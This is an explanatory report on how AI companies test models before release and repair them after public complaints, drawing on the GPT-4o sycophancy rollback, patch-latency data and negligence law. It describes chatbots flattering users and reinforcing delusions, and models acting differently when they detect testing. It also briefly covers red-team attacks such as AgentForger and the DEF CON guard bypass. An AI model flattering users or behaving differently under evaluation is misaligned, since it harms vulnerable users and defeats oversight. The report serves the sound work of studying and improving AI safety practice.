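# Safety fixes made after public complaints, and what they show about testing before release

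## How AI models are tested, released and repaired

A company that runs an AI model for the public can keep changing it after release, and companies often do so within days of an outcry. Usually, a company releases or updates a chatbot or image generator, users find that it does something harmful and post examples, journalists write about them, and the company removes the behaviour by the end of the week. A complaint-triggered fix is a change made after users, victims, journalists or officials have objected in public. Such a fix raises the question of why the company did not remove the behaviour before release if it could do so in a few days.

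In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company changed the model's instructions about three days after the rollout began and had withdrawn the whole version after about five days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) publicly describes, in unusual detail, the checks the update had passed.

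### Checks before release

Developers make an update of this kind through post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. They first show the model examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, which receive scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety or popularity with users. Training pushes the model towards answers that score higher. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one candidate model, and evaluates the candidate for launch.

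The easiest check to run is a fixed test set, also called offline evaluation. Developers send the candidate model a standing list of messages and score the answers, often with another model as the grader. Because the list stays the same, they can compare one version with the next. But the list covers only what somebody thought to include, and it becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied that model, reports that the company's recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the set no longer gave a useful signal. The company had built a harder set from longer conversations resembling real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that developers built these harder tests around cases that existing models were getting wrong, so the error rates don't show how often the model fails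 in ordinary use.

In hands-on testing, experienced staff talk to the new model at length and judge whether it feels helpful, respectful and in line with the company's written principles. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Testers can notice faults that no existing test covers, but their impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior from a model. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that before the original launch of GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months. OpenAI reserved this kind of testing for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. By that description, a routine update to a model already in service would not necessarily have received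 it.

In the last step, called an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. No test set can match the requests of real users. But these measures reflect what users liked, and users may like an answer that harms them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, identifies three limits of the usual prompt-based tests. The tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model. Their prompts are a distorted sample, since developers pick them for difficulty or severity. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. The study's remedy is deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations through the unreleased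 model. Another limit is that automated tests normally go through the API, the channel by which other software sends requests to a model, so a good result may not carry over to what users see in the chat window. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences in behaviour between chatbots in the chat window and the same companies' models reached through the API.

### Which checks can stop a launch

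In May 2025, only OpenAI's safety evaluations could formally block a release, and they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The company also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to hold back a release. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and some expert testers' unease did not outweigh the good metrics.

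Severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons have a separate procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company may not release a model that reaches the framework's "High" capability level until it judges that it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

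After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a rough proxy or a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Public documents since then show that it has followed through in part. By August 2025, the company was measuring sycophancy in GPT-5 on a fixed test set and in early A/B tests, though the relevant section of the system card doesn't give a score that would block a launch. That October, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future releases (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

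The power of tests to block a model has grown more visibly where the concern is that the model might act on its own. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions) that could block even wider use by its own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, again places alignment testing at the internal-use stage. The rules for severe risks are also changing. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version of its framework and had paused its largest planned training run of that type in the meantime.

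Launches are now sometimes delayed. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced security concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Pressure can also come from outside the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Both cases concerned security. For flattery, tone and emotional dependence, OpenAI has published a promise and a set of measurements, which are weaker evidence that these problems can block a release than a stated threshold would be.

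### Ways to change a model after release

Users interact with a system made of several parts. Software may screen the user's request first. The system then adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words. The model computes an answer using its weights, the numbers set during training, and more software may screen that answer. A company can make changes at any of these points, and those that leave the weights alone are usually the quickest.

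| Change | What it removes | What it leaves | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a feature off | Everything the feature produced, harmless output included | The same ability wherever else the product offers it | Minutes to hours |
| Blocking words or names | Requests or answers containing the listed words | Misspellings, synonyms, translations, descriptions | Minutes to hours |
| Changing the system prompt | Part of a general tendency, such as a tone | The trained tendency underneath | Hours |
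| Adding a filter | Whatever the filter recognises | Whatever it misses | Hours to adjust, days or weeks to build |
| Restoring an older version | Faults that arrived with the update | Faults the older version already had | About a day |
| Retraining | Part of the tendency itself | A lower rate of the same behaviour, perhaps new faults | Weeks to months |

The times for changing system prompts, restoring an earlier version and retraining come from cases with known dates. The other times are estimates based on the kind of work involved, and they exclude the time a company spends deciding.

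Switching a feature off is the only quick fix that stops all misuse of that feature, but it also takes it away from people who use it legitimately. Blocking a word is narrower. If a company blocks a singer's name in an image generator, a user can still ask for the person who sang a particular song, and someone who shares the singer's name can no longer use it.

Changing the system prompt has long been the standard quick repair for chatbots. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) described it as a way to patch a model without the time and expense of further training. It works because post-trained models follow instructions in their prompt. Companies can revise the prompt as often as they like. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) traces repeated changes within a single week to the prompt behind "Ask Grok", a function of the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and notes that users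 cannot see such edits. System prompts can also cause problems. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the GPT-4o update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

Changing a system prompt may not fully fix a model's behaviour. OpenAI says that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which examined five families of models whose weights anyone can inspect, suggests why. It found that models learn in post-training to back down when a user disputes their answer, and that how firmly a model holds its answers does not predict how often it backs down. A new prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a habit learned in training remains. New instructions can also over-correct. *FIGS*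 (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) put eight widely used models through simulated conversations in which a user pressed a point over five messages. The models tended to yield by default, but when told to put accuracy first, they became cold or dismissive towards users who had described real distress. A company testing only for flattery would have judged that instruction a success because it would not have measured the coldness.

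A filter is usually a classifier, a second, smaller model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. It can catch a paraphrase that a word list would miss, but when the harm is rare, most of its flags can be wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a filter catches 99% of such messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and flag 9,999 others, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. Setting the filter to flag fewer messages reduces false alarms but lets more real cases through. A filter also doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model without these outer safeguards, so a harm that a new filter hides from users can still appear in those tests.

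Rolling back, or restoring an older version, changes the weights in use. A company can do this without diagnosing the fault, as long as it knows that the earlier version did not have it. The full rollback of GPT-4o took around 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable while it replaced the model. Rolling back also removes whatever the update had improved. It cannot help when a new product has no earlier version or when every version shares the fault, and a company that has published its weights cannot recall the copies. OpenAI planned further changes to training, system prompts and testing after the rollback, which it listed in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

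Retraining is the slowest fix and the only one that acts on the model's underlying tendency. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On its fixed test, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 came out a little over three months after the rollback. In a later round, on mental health, OpenAI compared the version of 15 August 2025 with the update of 3 October. The work took longer than the seven weeks between them, since clinicians had been contributing for months.

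On the company's own test of difficult mental health conversations, that update raised the share of acceptable answers from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o saw a smaller gain, with 39% fewer undesired answers. The two figures use different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the measured improvement depends on who grades the answers and what they are compared with. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside study, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but still found substantial levels of harmful behaviour in updated models. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there was not yet an established way to fix the problem during training, because even carefully filtered training data can produce sycophancy.

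Companies often combine these methods. Alongside the October retraining, OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. When a behaviour becomes rarer after several such changes, outsiders can seldom tell which one caused the decline.

### The five points of the timeline

Cases are easier to compare when each is mapped to the same five points. The right-hand column uses the dates in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

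| Point | Meaning | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The model reaches general users | 24 to 25 April |
| First notice | The earliest moment at which the company can be shown to have been told of the problem, privately or publicly | 27 April at the latest |
| Public complaint | Users, victims, journalists or officials object in public | Between 24 and 27 April; the account gives no exact date |
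| First fix | The company makes its first change meant to reduce the behaviour | Late on 27 April, to the system prompt |
| Effective fix | A change holds when outsiders repeat the original request and close variants of it | Rollback complete about 29 April, subject to such tests |

These points may come in a different order. A researcher may warn the company before release, and a private warning may lead to a fix that the public never hears about. The first fix may be the effective one, or the effective one may come months later. A model can also have more than one release date, since users in an A/B test get it before everyone else, and a staggered launch like the one requested for GPT-5.6 has a different date for each customer. In such cases, the release date has to be given with the group it applies to.

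Patch latency is the time from a stated starting point to a fix. The starting point has to be stated because the figure can change greatly with it. OpenAI made its first fix to GPT-4o about three days after the rollout began and finished the rollback about five days after the rollout began. The first fix took less than a day if counted from the Sunday on which, by OpenAI's account, the problem had become clear.

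## What the speed of a fix measures

Patch latency is the sum of three waits, which is why the figure for GPT-4o depended so much on the starting point. A company first has to learn that something is wrong (the time to notice), then accept that the behaviour is a fault and choose to act (the time to decide), and finally make the change and deploy it (the time to build).

### One event, several latencies

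The figures can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, users find that a company's image generator will produce a kind of harmful picture.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The company releases the generator |
| 20 April | A researcher emails the company an example |
| 11 May, 08:00 | A newspaper publishes similar pictures |
| 11 May, 11:00 | Managers decide to act |
| 11 May, 17:00 | A new filter goes live |
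| 25 May | A second filter goes live and holds when outsiders reword the request |

The first filter went live nine hours after the newspaper's article, three weeks after the researcher's email and ten weeks after release. A company describing its own response would probably give the nine hours, while someone whose photograph a user had altered in March would care about the ten weeks. In that time, the company took seven weeks to notice the problem, three weeks to decide to fix it and six hours to build the filter. Measuring to the effective fix on 25 May adds two weeks to all three totals. Where a law sets a deadline, the choice of starting point can determine whether the company met it.

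In real cases, it is harder to separate the time before a company knew of a problem from the time it spent deliberating. If the researcher's email lay unread in a support queue, the company received notice on 20 April, but nobody able to act knew of the problem until May. An outsider would count those three weeks as deliberation. The company's own monitoring may also have detected the problem before anyone reported it, and outsiders seldom learn this without internal records.

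Software security has the same difficulty, even with better records. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates four dates for each security flaw: when it enters the code, when someone reports it, when a patch exists and when the public learns of it. Among the 94 flaws the paper examines in detail, the median time to a patch was 9 days and the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The second figure is not typical, because the researchers deliberately picked flaws with at least a year between the first trace in a project's records and disclosure. But the handling of the same flaws looks quick or very slow depending on which interval is measured, and the researchers could date the report, the patch and the disclosure for only about half of them.

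### Where the time goes

Companies often learn about faults in AI services from people. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in the company's other cloud services. A monitor can easily detect failed requests, but it records a fluent, harmful answer as a success.

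Reports from people also took longer to resolve. Staff passed 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' reports. On average, engineers took about 70% longer to contain a generative AI incident than other incidents (1.12 units of time compared with 0.65, though Microsoft does not disclose how long a unit is). Most of these incidents were slow or failed services, and only 14.5% involved bad output, so the study is indirect evidence about harmful content.

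Outsiders also need somewhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Where policies addressed a type of problem, they put ordinary security failures in scope 91% of the time, harmful output 45% and hallucination 17%. Yet most of the publicly recorded incidents that they compared with the policies concerned harmful content. A user who gets a dangerous answer may therefore have no private way to report it and post it online instead, which makes the public complaint the company's first notice. As a result, a company with no reporting channel can show a shorter time from first notice to fix than a company with one.

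A company can decide to fix a flaw very quickly when the reporter brings a working demonstration. SecurityWeek describes a flaw called AgentForger, which let an attacker plant a hidden agent and send it tasks by email. The security company Zenity reported it to OpenAI on 4 June. OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June, so building the fix took most of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and OpenAI reports fixing it within one business day. Neither fix followed a public outcry, but in both cases the reporter could show exactly what had gone wrong, which left little to argue about. A company can debate for weeks whether a chatbot is too flattering, because that is a matter of judgement.

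The best evidence on companies' decisions comes from a flaw that many of them shared. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from incidental signals such as the size or timing of data traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The systems differed, so harder engineering may explain some of the spread. But all the companies received notice of the same weakness in the same round of reports, so differences this large, from about two months to no fix at all, can hardly measure how predictable the flaw was.

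Building time depends heavily on the kind of remedy engineers accept. Faulty code caused 21.5% of all the Microsoft incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of them by changing code. They restored an earlier version in 15.2% of incidents, changed settings in 13.0% and improvised in 22.4%. Chen and colleagues explain that a code change must be designed and then go through the full release process, and that engineers on a tight deadline prefer whatever stops the symptom soonest. Incidents that already had a troubleshooting guide also ended sooner. A very short building time may therefore mean that the company had prepared well or used a blunt remedy.

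### Why security patches take longer

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful benchmark in *SoK*, a review of AI in security research published in November. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports of security flaws to the companies responsible and gives those companies 120 days to act. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Developers of Google's Chrome browser were faster, fixing flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report credited an AI system with finding the flaw, the 2026 median was 16 to 26 days.

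The Zero Day Initiative medians all fall just below the programme's deadline. Vendors seem to work to that deadline, so the medians partly measure the deadline itself. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

A three-day repair of a chatbot looks very quick next to these numbers. Much of the difference comes from where the product runs. A company that hosts its model controls the copy everyone uses, so it can edit a system prompt or adjust a filter in one place. A browser or operating system runs on customers' machines. Its maker has to find the cause, write new code, check that it works with many versions and configurations, and publish it. Then customers have to install it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that it can take over half a year for nine in ten computers in large organisations to have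 the new version. The 96 to 119 days don't include that time, because the count stops at release. A company that publishes its model's weights is in the same position as the browser maker.

Providers that host their own services can fix them quickly, but those that fixed the Whisper Leak flaw still took two to four months. A security patch should remove the cause of a flaw, whereas a prompt edit is more like the emergency step of switching off a vulnerable feature until a patch is ready. Retraining is closer to a patch, and it takes about as long as the software repairs do.

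### Whether publicity makes companies faster

Economists have studied this question for software since the early 2000s, when security researchers disagreed over whether to publish flaws at once or give vendors time to fix them first. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated how disclosure affected the speed of patching, using records from CERT/CC, a centre that relays reports to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a site that collected published flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws and flaws in open-source software sooner. They responded more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the case, which the economists thought might reflect CERT/CC's closer contact with vendors and the value of its analysis.

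The main difficulty with such studies is that flaws are not made public at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses the same research group's data for 2001 to 2003, plots the share of flaws still unpatched over time. Publicly disclosed flaws stay unpatched longer than privately reported ones, so publicity appears to slow vendors down. The post's explanation is that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed dangerous flaws first. The severity of the privately reported flaws would then explain why they seemed to be fixed faster.

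The post then fits a model that accounts for severity and concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer. That figure is doubtful. In this type of model, a Cox regression, a positive coefficient normally means that the event comes sooner. The post calculates a positive average effect for private reporting, which would mean that privately reported flaws were fixed faster. The post is useful for the pattern in the raw data and the likely reason for it, but the 2006 paper remains the better evidence on the effect of disclosure.

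For AI products, the closest equivalent is an audit of commercial face-analysis systems. An earlier study, *Gender Shades*, had publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ for misjudging the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of other people. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the systems. All three companies had released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This suggests that publicity helped, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos, so their results can't show how much those companies had improved over the same period without it.

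*Saving Face* (2020), a follow-up, found that the improvement was narrow. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification and still had large ones in other tasks. Auditors had publicly tested the companies on gender classification, and the companies seem to have fixed what was tested.

Publicity probably makes companies act sooner, mostly by shortening the time they take to decide. An angry headline can make a known problem a company's top priority within an hour, but it cannot do much to shorten a retraining run. When a fix comes the day after a scandal, its speed therefore partly reflects how much publicity the problem received.

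### The complaints that never lead to a fix

Patch latency can be measured only for problems that were fixed. Suppose users make 100 complaints about AI products, and the companies fix 12 within a week, fix eight some months later and ignore 80. Companies acted within a week in 60% of the 20 fixed cases, but in only 12% of all the cases. A study of only the fixed cases has selection bias, because it includes only complaints that a company chose to act on, and whatever led the company to act may also have led it to act quickly.

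The software figures have this problem too, since the Zero Day Initiative medians cover only flaws that vendors fixed. Lbath and colleagues separately measured the share of reports that led to a fix. It was 93% for Google's Project Zero, which sends carefully prepared reports to other companies, and between 5% and 26% for programmes that send reports in bulk to outside maintainers. These programmes differ in the severity, validity and age of what they report, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap.

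Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for company responses in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. The database's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, hoping that developers would explain what had gone wrong. The study covered 962 incidents and 4,743 reports on them. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response. Among incidents added since tagging began, 5.8% had one.

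Even these numbers are too favourable. The researchers read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response, which requires a public official statement from someone allegedly responsible. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. In others, a spokesperson replied to a journalist, often by blaming a customer or supplier. Five were official and proactive, but they promised improvement without explaining what the company would do differently. The study also found tentative signs that victims that were organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did.

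The 5.8% figure measures how often companies were recorded as acknowledging an incident, not how often they repaired their products. A company that fixed the fault without saying so counts as not responding, while one that issued a statement and changed nothing counts as responding. The entries come almost entirely from English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial stories, and a few contributors submitted a large share of them. Richards and colleagues therefore make no claim about AI incidents in general. Their study supports the narrower claim that a documented company response is unusual even among harms that reached the news. The well-known rapid reversals come from the small, unrepresentative group of incidents that did get a response.

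Some of the missing cases would have the opposite effect. If a company repairs a fault before anyone complains in public, news reports usually miss it, and the CAISI case is known because OpenAI described it. Open-source developers also fix some flaws before anyone reports them. For six of the 94 flaws that Sridharkumar and colleagues examined, the patch came before the report, by a median of 214 days. The public record therefore lacks both quick, quiet repairs and complaints that led to no repair. Unanswered complaints seem to be the larger group, given how many reported security flaws remain unfixed, but nobody has counted either group for chatbots or image generators.

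Survival analysis, a standard statistical method, can include cases that were still unfixed when observation ended. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) applied it to software vendors. To use it on AI products, researchers would need a dated list of complaints, compiled without regard to whether the company acted. A collection of famous fixes cannot replace that list, even if each fix is carefully dated, because it omits the complaints that never led to a fix.

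### Announced fixes and effective fixes

Most published figures for how long a fix took count up to the day the company said it had fixed the problem. An announcement shows only that the company changed something, and outsiders still have to test whether the fix works. Even in ordinary software, where a fault sits in particular lines of code, one study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. A behaviour spread across a model's weights is harder to remove, and users found ways round early restrictions on Grok's image tool.

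The simplest check is to send the original request again and see whether the model refuses. One refusal proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same request. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse problem at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 495 people tried to find flaws in an open language model called OLMo. The judges most often rejected reports that showed a single failure of a known kind, since one bad answer does not establish a systematic flaw. If a model gave a bad answer to the same request one time in fifty, 15 repeats would all come out clean about 74% of the time even without a fix. It takes roughly 300 clean answers in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

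The organisers also logged every prompt and answer, so that participants could not submit only the failures. The same precaution works against a company that shows only the refusals. A fair test of a fix would go roughly as follows:

1. Save the original requests and measure how often they succeed before the fix, if there is still time.
2. Write down the variants and the number of repeats before looking at any results. The variants should include rewordings, misspellings, other languages and requests spread over several messages.
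3. Run everything through the product that users have, and separately through any other app or channel that offers the same model.
4. Include harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, to see whether the fix blocks legitimate use.
5. Publish the full log (with dangerous content removed), and repeat the test after some weeks.

Testing the real product matters because small settings can undo a safeguard. At DEF CON, a second model called WildGuard was supposed to stop OLMo from answering harmful requests. While processing reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than intended. When it detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal directly. This made the system easier to trick, and testing WildGuard alone would not have revealed the weakness.

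The results also need a date, because later changes can bring the behaviour back. A company may replace the model, loosen an unpopular filter or rewrite the system prompt. If the behaviour returns, the time to the first successful test is still correct for the version that outsiders tested, and a new count begins with the version that failed.

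## What "foreseeable" means, and whether a fast fix shows it

Suppose that a company repairs its chatbot two days after an outcry, and outside tests confirm that the repair holds. Critics will often conclude that the company should have seen the problem coming. That conclusion runs together four different claims:

- **Foreseen:** someone at the company expected this kind of harm before release.
- **Foreseeable:** a reasonable developer, with the knowledge and tests available at release, would have expected this kind of harm.
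- **Findable:** a reasonable test before release would have shown the behaviour.
- **Feasible:** a remedy existed at release at acceptable cost, whether or not anyone saw the need for it.

A harm may be foreseen, foreseeable, detectable in testing or easy to fix without being all four. An engineer may predict a disaster on a hunch that no sensible colleague would have shared, which doesn't make the disaster foreseeable. A company may have good reason to expect that lonely users will grow dependent on a companion chatbot, but a two-week test won't show a dependence that takes months to form. A broad test can reveal a fault that nobody had thought of. And a fix may be readily available for a problem that nobody has any reason to suspect.

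They also require different evidence. Emails and memos can show that somebody foresaw a harm. Earlier incidents, published research and the practice of other developers are evidence of whether it was foreseeable. Running a test on the released version is the best way to learn whether testing would have found the behaviour. The speed of a fix is mainly evidence about feasibility, and the dispute is over how much it shows about the other three.

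### The negligence standard

Courts have long dealt with foreseeability because it is central to negligence law, which covers compensation for harm caused by carelessness. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A person is negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The primary factors in judging this are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions to reduce the risk.

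Under this definition, a defendant can be negligent without having foreseen the risk if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, adds that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is, so a developer cannot always use ignorance as an excuse when it chose not to test. But the law requires only ordinary care, which is more than minimal and less than extraordinary. In Zipursky's reading, the word "reasonably" in "reasonably foreseeable" requires jurors to consider whether it is fair to expect someone in the defendant's position to anticipate such remote consequences.

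The balance between these factors has a well-known formula. In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier along with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her. She sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because her attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke away. The appeal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner shared the blame. In his 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, which Jim Whitney edited for an economics course, Hand made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

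B < P × L

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He blamed the owner for the sinking, since an attendant could have called for help, but not for the collision, since an attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking away. Omitting a precaution therefore makes someone responsible only for the harm it would have prevented.

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer estimates a 2% chance of a harm that would cause a $5 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000. Under the formula, it would be negligent to leave out a filter that costs $30,000, but the developer would not be required to spend $400,000 on retraining. If the chance were only 0.2%, the expected loss would be $10,000, and the developer could leave out the filter too. Someone who learns after the scandal that the filter cost $30,000 knows B, the cost of the precaution, but still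 needs other evidence for P, the probability of harm as it looked before release.

B also includes more than the engineers' time. Perry (2024) describes the predominant view of the formula, that it encourages efficient conduct, but finds that courts hardly ever consider the harm that a precaution does to third parties. A news platform that holds back unconfirmed details about an alleged swindler lowers the risk of defaming an innocent person but raises the risk that an active swindler finds more victims. Similarly, a chatbot filter that blocks talk of self-harm may turn away a user who wanted help. If a quick fix does harm of this kind, its burden is greater than the hours spent building it.

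Zipursky objects more fundamentally that the three quantities can help a careful person decide what to do but don't capture what negligence means, which is falling short of what a reasonably prudent person would do. The balancing approach tends to assume that the defendant knew of a risk and accepted it, whereas the leading textbook treats most negligence as inadvertent. This point applies strongly to AI products, because nobody can estimate P for a hazard that nobody has thought of, and the dispute is then about whether someone should have thought of it.

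### How the description changes the verdict

A company can rarely predict the exact request that will embarrass it, and the law does not require it to. The leading British authority is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because anyone could have expected a boy who played with the lamps to burn himself, and a defendant escapes liability only if the harm differs in kind from what was foreseeable. In Lord Reid's view, it was no defence that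 a known source of danger had behaved unpredictably.

By the same reasoning, a developer that could expect users to ask how to make a poison cannot excuse itself because the successful request was written as a poem. But judges can disagree about what counts as a kind of harm. In 1964, an English court rejected the claim of a factory worker who was burned after a colleague knocked a lid into a vat of hot liquid. Moisture in the lid had turned to steam and made the liquid erupt. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but held that an eruption was not. The boy and the worker were both burned by a danger that others had left within reach, and much of the difference between the two results comes from how narrowly the judges described that danger.

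*Foreseeability Conventions*, a law review article on how courts settle such cases, traces this criticism to the American scholar Clarence Morris. He observed that an accident is unforeseeable when described in detail but foreseeable when described in general terms, and that no legal authority specifies which description judges should use. The standard example is *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case. Railway staff helped a passenger onto a moving train, his parcel of fireworks exploded, and a woman at the other end of the platform was hurt. Judge Cardozo described the event narrowly and found for the railway. Judge Andrews, dissenting, described it as carelessness by staff that injured someone on the platform.

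The same can be done with any failure of a chatbot. All four descriptions below could be true of one invented event.

| Description | Foreseeable before release? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gave a user harmful advice | Yes, for nearly any chatbot |
| It gave dangerous advice about medicines | Yes, for any chatbot that answers health questions |
| It agreed with a user who wanted to stop taking a prescribed drug | Yes, if developers knew that such models tend to agree |
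| On its third day, it praised a user for replacing heart tablets with a tea from a novel | No |

Every release would count as careless under the first description, and none would under the last. For AI products, a sensible level of description is one at which a developer could have written a test or built a safeguard. Nobody can test for "harmful advice" in general, but a developer can write 200 messages in which users propose to stop taking their medicine and check how the model answers.

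According to *Foreseeability Conventions*, courts decide how specifically a harm must have been foreseeable mostly by habit, and the habits differ between branches of law. In tort, judges describe the harm generally, which favours compensation. In contract, they ask whether the parties could have expected the particular loss. In criminal cases, they are stricter still, to avoid harsh punishment. The article's example is a dust explosion that killed six workers at a chewing gum factory. The owners had known that the dust could explode, which the article says would have meant substantial liability in tort, but a New York court dismissed the criminal case because this particular explosion was not foreseeable. A failure of an AI product could likewise be foreseeable in a suit for compensation but not in a prosecution.

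A careless person is liable only if the danger that made the conduct careless is the one that caused the harm. Zipursky gives the classic example of a father who hands a child a loaded gun, which she drops on somebody's foot. The father was careless because the gun might go off, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so he is not liable for that injury. Similarly, a memo warning that a chatbot will leak private data is not evidence that its maker should have foreseen that the chatbot would encourage delusions.

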